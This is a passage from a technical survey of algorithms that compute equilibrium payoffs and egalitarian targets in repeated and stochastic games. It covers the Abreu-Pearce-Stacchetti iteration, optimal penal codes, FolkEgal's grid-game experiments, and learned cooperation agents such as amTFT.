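where *g*(*a*) is the pair of stage-game payoffs. The pair *w* is the promise. Let *h*ᵢ(*a*) be player *i*'s temptation, the most that player could gain today by deviating, and let *p*ᵢ be the player's lowest possible payoff from tomorrow on, which serves as the threat. Complying is at least as good as deviating if

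*w*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ(*a*) × (1 − δ)/δ.

The algorithm starts with a set that contains every equilibrium payoff, such as the set of all feasible payoffs. For each joint action, it finds the promises in the current set that satisfy this condition for both players, and computes the payoffs *v* they produce. These payoffs and all their weighted averages form the next set. The algorithm repeats these steps until the set stops shrinking.

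The CD/DC game is small enough to do this by hand. The feasible and enforceable payoffs form a triangle with corners at (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 1.588) and (1.517, 0.3). The threat is 0.3 for each player.

| Joint action | Temptation | Promise needed at δ = 0.25 | Promise needed at δ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 for each | 3.3 for each | 4.86 for each |
| CD | 0.2 for Row | 0.9 for Row | 1.21 for Row |
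| DC | 0.3 for Column | 1.2 for Column | 1.67 for Column |
| DD | none | any | any |

At δ = 0.25, no promise in the triangle supports CC, but some support CD and DC. The best promise for Column after CD is (0.9, 0.953), which lies on the long edge of the triangle. It produces

0.75 × (0.1, 1.8) + 0.25 × (0.9, 0.953) = (0.3, 1.588),

which is one of the corners. In the same way, DC with the promise (0.667, 1.2) produces the corner (1.517, 0.3), and DD repeated forever produces the third. The triangle reproduces itself, so the algorithm stops after one iteration. Every feasible and enforceable payoff pair is an equilibrium payoff, even though δ is only 0.25.

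At δ = 0.18, Column needs a promise of 1.67 before it will play its part in DC, but Column's highest payoff in the triangle is 1.588. The first iteration therefore drops DC. CD survives this iteration because the original triangle contains promises above the 1.21 that Row needs. Row's highest payoff in the new set is only 0.52, so the second iteration drops CD. Row would play its part in CD only in return for DC later, and Column won't play its part in DC. Only DD is left, and each further iteration shrinks the set towards (0.3, 0.3) by a factor of 0.18.

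The algorithm has to start from a large set. At δ = 0.25, the single point (0.3, 0.3) also reproduces itself, so an algorithm that started there would never find the rest of the triangle.

### What a public coin adds

The step that adds weighted averages assumes that the players can act on a random signal they both observe, such as a coin toss before each round. Fudenberg and Maskin's result from the first section, that patient players don't need the coin, doesn't apply to players with a fixed discount factor. In the CD/DC game with a coin, the whole triangle is available when the discount factor is above 0.189, and only mutual D is available when it is below. Strict alternation without a coin requires a discount factor of at least 0.2.

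Between the two values, the coin works because strict alternation promises Row more than it needs. At δ = 0.195, Column needs a promise of 1.54 to accept a DC round but gets only 1.51, while Row needs only 1.13 to accept a CD round and gets 1.52. A coin can sometimes give Column a second consecutive turn, which raises the promise to Column enough without losing Row's cooperation.

The coin also lets players reach some payoffs without the actions that usually produce them. The pair (0.8, 0.8) lies inside the triangle, so at δ = 0.25 the players can reach it on average by randomising among plans that start with CD, DC and DD, although they still can't get it by choosing C in every round.

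Fairness then depends on when one measures it. With δ = 0.19, each player can expect the egalitarian payoff of 0.926 before the first toss, but after it, the player who has to give way first can expect at most 0.37 (Row) or 0.30 (Column). To make their expected payoffs equal again after every round, the players can toss a new coin each round, selecting CD with probability 18/35, but this requires a discount factor of at least 0.324.

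Players without a trusted device can simulate a coin flip with a jointly controlled lottery. Both name heads or tails at the same moment, and the result depends on whether their choices match. If either player chooses at random, the other can't influence the odds.

### How the algorithms store the set

The triangle was easy because it has only three corners. In larger games, the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti can produce more corners in each iteration, up to |*A*|^(*n* + 1) after *n* iterations, where |*A*| is the number of joint actions. With only four joint actions, there could be more than four million corners after ten iterations. The later algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid this growth.

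Mark Cronshaw and David Luenberger (1994) restricted the method to strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all players behave identically after every history. The players then receive equal payoffs, so the algorithm can work with a single number instead of a pair. But such equilibria exclude turn-taking, which is the only way for players with intermediate patience to do better than mutual D in games like CD/DC.

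Kenneth Judd, Sevin Yeltekin and James Conklin (2003) allow unequal payoffs and keep the number of edges fixed. Their algorithm encloses the set of equilibrium payoffs in a polygon whose edges face a fixed list of directions. In each iteration, it solves a linear program for every direction and every joint action to find how far the new set extends. The final polygon contains all equilibrium payoffs and may contain others. The method also computes an inner polygon that contains only equilibrium payoffs, so the error is at most the gap between the two polygons.

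*An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2014) shows that most of the corners are unnecessary. Suppose *v* is a corner of the final set, produced by joint action *a* and promise *w*, so that *v* lies between *g*(*a*) and *w*. If both players strictly preferred to comply, moving the promise a little towards *v* would still give an equilibrium payoff. Then *v* would lie between two other points of the set and could not be a corner. The only exception is when the players repeat *a* forever, so that *v*, *w* and *g*(*a*) coincide. At every other corner, at least one player is indifferent between complying and deviating.

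Each player is indifferent along a straight line, and a line crosses the boundary of a convex set at most twice, so two players give at most four candidates per joint action, and the algorithm keeps only these. Abreu and Sannikov tighten the bound to 3|*A*| corners in the final set. For the CD/DC game this bound is 12, and the set has three corners. Before their result, nobody knew whether the number of corners was finite. Once the algorithm has shown which player is indifferent at each corner, one can often find the exact corners by solving a few simultaneous equations.

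This argument doesn't bound the number of corners for three or more players. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives an example with infinitely many.

An agent needs a strategy as well as a list of payoffs. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, compute both. For two players, their algorithm starts with a single square that covers the range of payoffs. It deletes a square if no joint action, combined with a promised future payoff from the remaining squares, produces a payoff inside it. When it can't delete any more, it cuts each remaining square into four and repeats the process.

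The squares that survive become the states of a finite-state machine. Each has a joint action, a next square if both players comply, and a punishment square for each player who might deviate. The algorithm stops when the machines' payoffs are within a chosen error ε of their targets and no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Unlike the method of Judd and his colleagues, it can handle mixed actions, and it works in games without a one-shot equilibrium in pure actions. One version doesn't use the coin but may miss some mixed equilibria.

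This can take a long time to compute. The algorithm is guaranteed to succeed once the squares have sides of ε(1 − δ)/2. With payoffs between 0 and 1.8, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, there could be almost 13 million squares. The algorithm often stops earlier, but in a Battle of the Sexes with four joint actions it took 15 seconds for an error of 0.5 and 1,750 seconds for an error of 0.025.

| Algorithm | What it stores | What it delivers | Main limitation |
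|---|---|---|---|
| Cronshaw and Luenberger | Payoffs common to all players | Strongly symmetric equilibria | No turn-taking |
| Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin | Edges in fixed directions | Outer and inner bounds | Pure actions, needs a coin |
| Abreu and Sannikov | At most four points per joint action | Convergence to the exact set | Two players, pure actions, needs a coin |
| Burkov and Chaib-draa | Small squares or cubes | Approximate set and machines that play it | Slow at high accuracy |

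Abreu and Sannikov's algorithm looks like the best starting point for an agent that has to choose a fair target in a two-player game. It returns a polygon as a short list of corners, and the fairness rules from the earlier sections require only that polygon and a threat point.

### Giving punishers a reason to punish

All these algorithms use the lowest payoff in the current set as the threat. In the CD/DC game, that threat is mutual D, which is a one-shot equilibrium, so players need no further incentive to carry it out. Harsher punishments can hurt the punisher too, and discounting makes them harder to enforce.

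An example from Fudenberg and Maskin shows the problem. Mutual C pays each player 1 and mutual D pays each −1. If only one player chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Both minimax values are 0, because a player can always get at least 0 by choosing C. Suppose the target gives each player 0.5, from three rounds of mutual C for every round of mutual D. A player who chooses C in a round meant for mutual D gains 1. To cancel this gain, the other player has to choose D alone for about two rounds, which lowers the deviator's payoff by 0.5 per round and the punisher's by 2.5.

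The punisher therefore needs to fear a punishment about five times as long, and whoever carries out that one needs to fear a longer one still, so the lengths grow from 2 to 10, 50 and 250 rounds. If players care about long-run averages, the punishments can keep getting longer without limit. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a player who carries out the 50-round punishment loses almost 100 points in today's terms. Even a permanent punishment would take away at most 50, so no threat is large enough to make the player do it.

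Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments, which restart after any further deviation, avoid this problem for two players because both punish each other at the same time. In this example, both choose D after a deviation and then return to the target. Refusing to punish only delays the return. If a coin flip determines the DD rounds, one round of mutual D is enough punishment for any discount factor of 2/3 or more.

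Abreu had published a more general principle in 1988. One plan for normal play and one punishment plan for each player are enough, so punishments never need to depend on the whole history of deviations. Each punishment plan is the worst equilibrium for the player it targets. Whenever a player deviates from any plan, including a punishment plan, that player's own punishment plan starts from the beginning. Abreu called the set of punishment plans an optimal penal code. This principle explains why the algorithms can use a single threat per player.

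Burkov and Chaib-draa test their algorithm on a game between two firms that choose low, medium or high output. The game shows how much a good code can achieve.

| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Firm 1: medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| Firm 1: high | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

Both firms produce medium output in the one-shot equilibrium. If they punish deviations from low output by returning to this equilibrium forever, low output is stable only when 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, or δ ≥ 5/8.

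They can do better with a punishment that lasts one round. If firm 1 deviates, firm 2 chooses high output once while firm 1 chooses medium, and then both return to low output. Counted from the start of the punishment, firm 1 gets −4(1 − δ) + 10δ, or 14δ − 4. It has reason to accept the −4, because choosing low output instead would earn 0 and restart the punishment. Firm 2 gets 5 and could get 7 by choosing medium output, but would then be punished in the same way. Low output is now stable if

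10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + δ(14δ − 4),

which holds from δ = 5/14, or about 0.36. This is close to the best that any code could do, since below 1/3 a firm would deviate even if it got 0 forever afterwards.

Burkov and Chaib-draa cite Abreu for the claim that (10, 10) is an equilibrium payoff only if δ is above 4/7. The one-round punishment shows that this can't be the lower limit. The figure fits a harsher code, in which firm 1 gets −4 once and then 3 forever, while firm 2 gets 5 and then 15. At δ = 4/7, this stream of payoffs is worth exactly 0 to firm 1, its minimax value. With δ = 0.6, their algorithm kept (10, 10) in the set and produced a machine equivalent to Abreu's code. They believe no algorithm had computed such a code before.

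With three or more players, punishing everyone at once may not work, because there may be no single joint action that keeps all their payoffs low enough. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the players who punish the deviator. These players hold the deviator to the minimax value for a limited time. Play then moves permanently to a new target, which gives each punisher slightly more than they would get in this final phase if they had been the deviator. A punisher who refuses to take part loses this bonus permanently, which outweighs the loss from a few bad rounds if δ is high enough.

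The players' payoffs must be able to move separately for this to work. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which they can't. Three players each choose one of two actions, and all of them get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. But whatever probabilities the three use, at least two of them lean towards the same action or are evenly split, and the remaining player can get at least 1/4 by choosing that action. If *x* is the lowest equilibrium payoff, then

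*x* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*x*,

so *x* is at least 1/4 for every discount factor below 1. The players can't reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator equally, and the folk theorem fails.

### When players see only a signal

So far, every player has seen what the others did. But firms, for example, may see only the market price, which also depends on chance. The method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti covers this case by attaching a separate promised future payoff to each signal, such as each price. A deviation then makes bad signals more likely but does not trigger the threat with certainty.

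*An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Both players see the same signal, which is either good or bad. The good signal appears with probability 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/2 if only one does, and 1/4 if neither does.

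A player who defects on a cooperating partner gains 1 and lowers the chance of a good signal by 1/6. To deter this, the payoff promised after a good signal must exceed the one promised after a bad signal by at least 6(1 − δ)/δ. Bad signals also appear in a third of the rounds in which both cooperate, so the players sometimes receive the lower promise even though nobody has cheated. If both lose equally after a bad signal, each player's expected loss on the scale of one round is 1/3 × 6 = 2, which is the entire gain from cooperation. The players then can't do better than mutual defection, however patient they are.

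Unequal play can do better. When only Row is supposed to cooperate, a defection by Row lowers the chance of a good signal from 1/2 to 1/4, which makes the defection easier to detect. Column isn't tempted to deviate, so the players can shift future payoff from Column to Row after a good signal instead of both losing after a bad one. Karabegovic's algorithm finds equilibrium payoffs beyond mutual defection at δ = 0.9, but none at 0.8 or below. If the players could see each other's actions, δ = 1/3 would be enough to sustain mutual cooperation.

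The algorithm alternates between describing each polygon by its corners and by its edges, using whichever makes the next step easier. The number of corners still grows quickly. At δ = 0.9, the exact version took about 64 hours to reach the 17th iteration. A version that smooths the boundary by dropping minor corners finished in about ten minutes, after 44 iterations. The exact version gives an upper bound on the set of equilibrium payoffs even if it is stopped early. The faster version can't strictly guarantee an upper bound, because dropping a corner may cut off some equilibrium payoffs. The program handles two players with up to three actions each and up to four signals.

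### Testing for cheating

Players may also see every action but not the probabilities used to choose it. If Column has agreed to choose C half the time and chooses D five times in a row, Row can't be sure whether Column cheated or was unlucky. Capitaine and colleagues let the players run a statistical test on each other and switch permanently to a one-shot equilibrium when someone fails it.

The first test runs after every round. It uses each player's past choices to estimate how often they choose each action, then divides the estimated probability of each new action by the agreed probability. It multiplies these ratios together across rounds. The product tends to stay low for honest players and grow for cheaters. With two players and a permitted 5% risk of ever punishing someone wrongly, punishment starts when either player's product reaches 40.

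If a player should choose C and D equally often but always chooses D, the product after *n* rounds is 2^*n*/(*n* + 1), which passes 40 in the ninth round. A player who chooses D 60% of the time would typically last around 300 rounds before the product passes 40, but would gain much less per round.

Players must be more patient when cheating takes longer to detect. If detection takes τ rounds on average, δ^τ must be roughly as high as δ would need to be with immediate detection. For example, a target that requires a discount factor of 2/3 with immediate detection requires about 0.956 when detection takes nine rounds.

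This test's guarantee covers only cheaters who use the same probabilities in every round, and the resulting equilibrium is not subgame perfect. A player with a long honest record can cheat for a while before the product grows large enough.

The second test divides the game into batches, compares the frequencies in each batch with the agreed probabilities, and then discards them, so a good record no longer protects a cheater. The guarantee covers every kind of deviation, and the strategies are approximately subgame perfect except after histories that are unlikely to occur. But each batch carries a small risk of a false alarm, so if the agreed plan requires players to randomise and the test is not too lenient, honest players are certain to be punished permanently at some point.

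The proof also requires the players to be extremely patient. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, it uses batches of about 1.1 million rounds and a discount factor within six billionths of 1. Shorter batches may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Players who can follow a fixed schedule or a public coin instead of randomising privately don't need the tests.

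## FolkEgal and games with changing states

In the games so far, the players faced the same payoff table in every round. A stochastic game has several states, each with its own payoff table, and the players' joint action moves play to a new state, sometimes at random. Two players who walk across a board towards their goals are playing a stochastic game, because every step changes what each of them can do next.

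In 2008, Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the folk-theorem approach to these games with an algorithm called FolkEgal. They treat a whole stochastic game as one round. Every round begins in the same state and continues after each step with probability γ. When a round ends, another begins, and the players care about their average payoff per round. With γ = 0.95, a round lasts 20 steps on average unless a player ends it earlier.

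Littman and Stone's algorithm takes as input a table with one row for each of a player's strategies. In a stochastic game, a strategy has to specify an action for every state. On a board with nine cells, two players can stand in 72 arrangements, so a player with five possible moves has 5^72, or about 2 × 10^50, strategies. That counts only strategies that ignore the past and never randomise. There is no limit to the number of strategies that use the history of the round, because a round has no maximum length. FolkEgal works directly from the rules of the game instead of a table, and the rules fit on a page.

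### Threats and joint plans

FolkEgal finds the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to by treating player 1's payoffs as a zero-sum game, as Littman and Stone do. Shapley showed in 1953 how to solve zero-sum stochastic games by value iteration. The method starts with a guess at the value of each state. For each state, it builds a payoff table in which every entry is the immediate payoff plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. The minimax value of this table becomes the new guess for that state. Each repetition shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

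Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example that one can solve by hand. There are two states, play switches between them after every joint action, and γ is 0.9. The first state is matching pennies, with a minimax value of 0. In the second, player 1 gets 0 or 3 from one action and 2 or −1 from the other, which gives a minimax value of 1. The values of the two states therefore satisfy

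*V*₁ = 0.9*V*₂ and *V*₂ = 1 + 0.9*V*₁,

so player 1 can guarantee 4.74 from the first state and 5.26 from the second.

FolkEgal solves one such game for each player to find the threat point, the attack strategies and the defensive strategies. Exact solutions can require irrational numbers, so the algorithm works to a chosen accuracy and returns an approximate equilibrium.

The other ingredient is the best joint plan for a given pair of weights. This is the plan that a single decision-maker controlling both players would choose to maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs, with weight *w* on player 1's and 1 − *w* on player 2's. Finding it means solving a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a stochastic game, which standard methods do in polynomial time. At least one optimal plan never randomises, which makes deviations easy to detect. Each choice of *w* yields a payoff pair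 on the boundary of the feasible region and a plan that achieves it.

### Searching over the weights

With *w* = 1, the joint plan gives player 1 as much as possible. Call its payoff pair R. With *w* = 0, the plan does the same for player 2 and gives a pair L. If player 1's advantage is no larger than player 2's even at R, then R is the egalitarian target, and the same reasoning applies to L with the players reversed. Otherwise L and R lie on opposite sides of the line of equal advantage, which starts at the threat point and adds the same amount to both payoffs. The target is where this line meets the boundary of the feasible region. FolkEgal searches for it as follows:

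1. It chooses the weight *w* at which L and R have the same weighted value.
2. It computes the best joint plan for this weight, which gives a payoff pair P.
3. If P is no better than L and R, no feasible payoffs lie beyond the straight line between them. The players then mix the plans for L and R across rounds so that their advantages are equal.
4. If P is better, it replaces L or R, whichever is on the same side of the line of equal advantage, and the search continues.

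The search is fast because each step rules out a large area. L and R each maximised some weighted payoff, so each lies on a straight line beyond which nothing is feasible. These two lines and the line from L to R form a triangle containing all of the boundary still being searched. Finding P rules out everything beyond the line through P parallel to LR, which cuts off the top of the triangle and leaves a strip with LR as its lower edge.

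Suppose P replaces R. The new triangle has a corner at L, and the side opposite L lies on the upper edge of the strip. The rest of the strip has the same height as the new triangle, and its lower edge, LR, is longer than that side, so it has a larger area. The new triangle therefore has less than half the area of the old one.

A small triangle also means a small error. The first triangle has a right angle opposite LR, and this angle widens at each step, so LR is always the longest side. The triangle's height can't exceed its longest side, so with an area of *ν* the height is at most √(2*ν*). If the search stops and the players mix L and R, they lose at most this much advantage. From a first triangle of area *ν*₀, an error of at most ε requires no more than about

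*T* = log₂(2*ν*₀/ε²)

steps. With payoffs between 0 and 100, the first area is at most 5,000, and 27 steps are enough for an error of 0.01. Each further decimal place takes six or seven more.

### Five games on a grid

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small board games. At each step, both players simultaneously move to a neighbouring cell or stand still. They can't walk through each other, and if both try to enter the same cell, a coin toss decides who gets it. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 100, each move subtracts 1 and standing still subtracts nothing. The round ends as soon as either player reaches a goal, so both can score only if they arrive at the same moment.

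FolkEgal was compared with three other methods. In the security method, both players use their defensive strategies. In the friend method, each player assumes that the other is trying to help. The third method computes a correlated equilibrium in every state. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared device draws a joint action at random and tells each player only their own part, and neither player gains by disobeying.

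| Game | Security | Friend | Correlated | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | −200, −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the coordination game, the players only have to pass each other without colliding. In chicken, both prefer a path through the centre, and the alternative is through a wall that a player can pass only half the time. The correlated method sends one player through the centre and the other through the wall. The second player gets 43.7, no more than when both play defensively. Under FolkEgal's plan, one player goes through the centre first, walks around the goal and waits beside it until the other catches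 up. The first player loses about a point by taking this detour, so the players swap roles every round. Each gets slightly less than the player sent through the centre under the correlated method, but their total rises from 132 to 167.

The prisoner's dilemma has a shared goal in the centre, two steps away, and a private goal for each player three steps away. If both head for the centre, each has an even chance of getting there first. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both players to their private goals, for 88.3 points each, but it found a slightly better plan. One player waits beside the shared goal, losing no points for waiting, and enters when the other reaches the private goal. The waiting player gets 89.3 and the other 88.3, and the players alternate roles. The waiting player could get 94 by entering a step early, but would then lose at least 42 points in a single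 round of punishment.

In the compromise game, neither player can score unless the other steps aside. With the friend method, each player expects the other to do so, and they collide until the round ends, using up 20 steps. With the correlated method, player 1 steps into player 2's goal, player 2 walks past into a corner and waits, and player 1 returns to the start. Both are then three steps from their goals and set off together. FolkEgal finds a shorter route of five steps. One player moves into the space between the goals while the other waits in front of its own goal, and they again swap roles.

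The asymmetric game shows how the final mixing works. Each step costs 10 here, and player 1 can reach the nearer of its two goals only if player 2 gives way. The correlated method finds a plan in which both walk to goals on the far side and arrive together. Player 2 stands still for one step to let player 1 get ahead, and saves the cost of that step, so the payoffs are L = (32.13, 42.13). At the other extreme, player 2 steps aside and player 1 takes the near goal, for R = (85, −10). The threat point is (0, 0). If the players spend a share *x* of rounds on R, their advantages are equal when

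32.13 + 52.87*x* = 42.13 − 52.13*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.095, or 2 in every 21 rounds, and 37.2 for each player. As in the CD/DC game, the Nash bargaining solution is almost the same, with R in 10.0% of rounds.

Player 2 loses 10 in each of those R rounds, so it would rather refuse. Refusing gains it at most 110, because a goal is worth 100 and it avoids the loss of 10. Three rounds at the minimax value reduce its payoff by 3 × 37.2 = 111.6, so a three-round punishment phase is long enough.

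The method based on correlated equilibria did better than Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected. It doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but it found one in all five games, including some they had designed to make it fail. It doesn't converge in certain other games, though, and it reached the egalitarian target only in the coordination game. It also relies on a single value per state for each player. Garrido-Merchán describes a result by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showing that two games can assign the same values to every joint action in every state and still have different equilibria, so no rule based only on these values can find the right equilibrium in both.

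### Games that never start over

FolkEgal relies on the game restarting after each round, so a deviation can't do lasting damage to the players' position, and the players can always punish it in a later round. Without restarts, the minimax values change with the state, and a player may be able to move the game permanently into a state that suits them. *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* points out that even a single equilibrium can then be hard to find, whereas players in an ordinary repeated game can always repeat a one-shot equilibrium. In 1995, Prajit Dutta proved a folk theorem for stochastic games with patient players who see each other's actions.

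The Breakup Game, an example from MacDermed and Isbell, shows one of the difficulties. Two players take turns to pass or exit, and passing pays nothing. The game ends with payoffs of (1, −2) if player 1 exits and (2, −1) if player 2 exits. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. If player 2 always exits, player 1 should pass and wait for the payoff of 2. If player 1 always passes, player 2 should pass too and lose nothing. But then player 1 should exit, and if player 1 always exits, player 2 should exit first to reduce its loss. This leads back to the first case, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

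Researchers therefore compute a set of payoff pairs for each state, just as Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method computes one set for a repeated game. *Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) presented such an algorithm for players who can talk before they act. *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, 2011) presented a version that was about 240 times faster on small random two-player games.

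The faster algorithm, QPACE, repeatedly shrinks these sets. Like Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin's algorithm, it describes them by edges in fixed directions. In each iteration, it averages the sets of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the immediate payoffs. It keeps only the payoffs that a correlated equilibrium can achieve when a deviation leads to permanent punishment. At the end, the players can apply any bargaining rule to the starting state's set.

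Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, object that these earlier algorithms lack the formal analysis needed to support their main claims. They supply proofs for a similar method, in which a coordinator privately recommends an action to each player at every step. The method finds an equilibrium that is nearly as good for the coordinator as the best exact one, and in which players can gain only slightly by disobeying. If *e* is the product of these two tolerances and 1 − γ, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in (1/*e*)^(*n* + 1) for *n* players. The method has to allow players a small gain from disobeying because, otherwise, even roughly approximating the best equilibrium is NP-hard.

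These equilibria are easier to compute because they depend on the history of play. If recommendations may depend only on the current state, approximating the best equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players, at most four actions each and three steps. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding any such equilibrium, good or bad, is intractable even if only one of two players moves at a time and players must decide whether to obey before they see their recommendation. When recommendations can depend on history, *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an algorithm that approximates the best correlated equilibrium of two-player games with alternating moves. As the required accuracy increases, its running time grows only with the number of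 digits.

A coordinator could use such methods to find a fair target. Because the set of achievable payoffs is convex, one could set the coordinator's payoff to a weighted sum of the players' payoffs and search over the weights, as FolkEgal does. Players without a coordinator need a different approach. Abreu and colleagues compute the subgame-perfect equilibria that players can reach with pure actions and a public coin. Where no player is close to deviating, their algorithm solves directly for the value of following the current plan. It uses slower, step-by-step updates only where a player is indifferent between complying and deviating. In preliminary simulations, it was much faster than existing methods.

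### Learned policies in place of exact ones

All these algorithms go through the states one by one, which is impossible in a video game where a state is a screen full of pixels. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) replaced the exact solutions with neural networks. Its agent, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), plays one long game with an unknown partner, so it has to punish within that game.

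The agent first learns two policies by playing against copies of itself. For the cooperative policy, the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, and for the selfish policy it is the agent's own payoff. In the actual game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running account of the partner's gains from deviating:

1. If the partner makes an unexpected move, amTFT simulates many continuations in which both players cooperate from then on.
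2. It runs the same simulations from the move that the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner.
3. It adds the difference in the partner's average payoff to the account.
4. When the account passes a threshold, amTFT plays selfishly for *k* moves and then returns to cooperation. It chooses *k* by simulation so that the partner loses more than the partner has gained.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best by cooperating with amTFT if the policies and values are exact. Another condition is that, in every state, mutual cooperation is better for the partner than mutual selfishness by more than the largest temptation divided by the discount factor.

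The agent was tested in Coins, a game where two players collect coins on a board of 25 cells. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

| Policy in Coins | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against a selfish partner, relative to playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
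| Cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate. The same was true in a version of Pong in which the scorer of each goal gains 1 and the other player loses 2. Grim trigger is Lerer and Peysakhovich's adaptation of FolkEgal to a single game. It plays selfishly forever after the first move that differs from its own cooperative policy. Such a move soon occurs because learned policies can differ in many moves that don't affect anyone's payoff. FolkEgal's own players avoid this problem because they compute the same plan. But the comparison shows that agents with learned policies should judge a deviation by its effect on payoffs.

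Learning weakens several of FolkEgal's guarantees, starting with the threat point. A self-play score measures only how two particular policies do against each other. In Garrido-Merchán's two-state game, for instance, player 1 gets 6.71 with one fixed strategy against one fixed opponent, although no strategy can guarantee player 1 more than 4.74. A selfish policy's score may overstate what it could secure against a hostile partner. The policy may also be a weaker punishment than a true attack strategy, and selfish self-play may not converge.

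amTFT only estimates the partner's gains. Raising the threshold protects honest partners from false alarms but lets cheaters take more. For repeated games without states, the tests by Capitaine and colleagues limit the risk of punishing an honest player, but amTFT has no comparable bound. A partner who always plays selfishly can also exploit amTFT each time it returns to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that all cooperative policies divide the total the same way, so their theorem does not address fairness. In the asymmetric grid game, the total is 75 at R and 74.3 at the egalitarian target. An agent trained to maximise the sum would aim for (85, −10) in every round, and player 2 would do better by standing still. Designers can train the cooperative policy on another objective, such as one that penalises inequality, but two agents with different objectives may punish each other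 for honest play.

Less research has addressed learning the egalitarian target itself. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) left games with states for future research. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes FCL, an algorithm that pursues this target in stochastic games whose rules the players don't know at first. FCL also has to deter partners from exploiting it by using a different algorithm.

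A partner who is still learning creates another difficulty. Garrido-Merchán shows that a learner faces an ordinary one-player problem if everyone else's strategy is fixed and uses finite memory. If the others are learning too, the problem keeps changing, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested only the easier case, in which a selfish learner played Coins against a fixed partner. The learner learned to cooperate with amTFT but exploited an unconditional cooperator. They couldn't repeat the test in Pong because training was unstable.

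In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge when punishment is worthwhile. Each agent can give up some of its own reward to reduce another's. A neural network learns which of the other players' actions would hurt the agent most, and the agent punishes those actions in proportion to their severity. If past punishment hasn't reduced the harmful behaviour, the agent punishes less often. In a version of Coins, the players' total reward was 24.6 with this network and 0.01 without it.

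Tang and colleagues' proof covers only a repeated public goods game, which has no changing states. Five players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pool, which is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of their own payment, so withholding it gains 0.4. Fines from the four other players should deter this if each fine is above 0.1. In the experiments, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when the cost of punishing was low, while 0.3 was enough at every cost tested. The game's designers also added the fines themselves, whereas FolkEgal has to build its threats from moves the game already allows.

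## S++ and S#: computed targets in play with people

The tests in the previous section paired programs with programs. A computed target is harder to reach with people, who haven't worked out the same target, may not think it fair, and won't play thousands of rounds while a program learns. In 2014, the computer scientist Jacob Crandall presented S++, an algorithm that computes several targets from the payoff table before play begins, then learns during play which ones its partner will accept. Over the next six years, he and his colleagues tested S++ and a talking version, S#, with hundreds of people. Both programs predate agents built on language models.

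### From a payoff table to a list of targets

Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, accepts a schedule as a target if it meets three conditions:

1. It repeats one joint action or alternates between two. A partner is unlikely to recognise a longer pattern within tens of rounds.
2. It gives both players at least their minimax values. (Crandall's wording asks for more than that, but his list for the Prisoner's Dilemma includes mutual defection, which gives exactly the minimax values.)
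3. Some punishment makes following the schedule the partner's best response.

His Prisoner's Dilemma has six such targets. In 50 random games with five actions per player, the number ranged from 18 to 187.

The game of Chicken shows what these lists look like. Each player can yield or insist.

| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1.00 |
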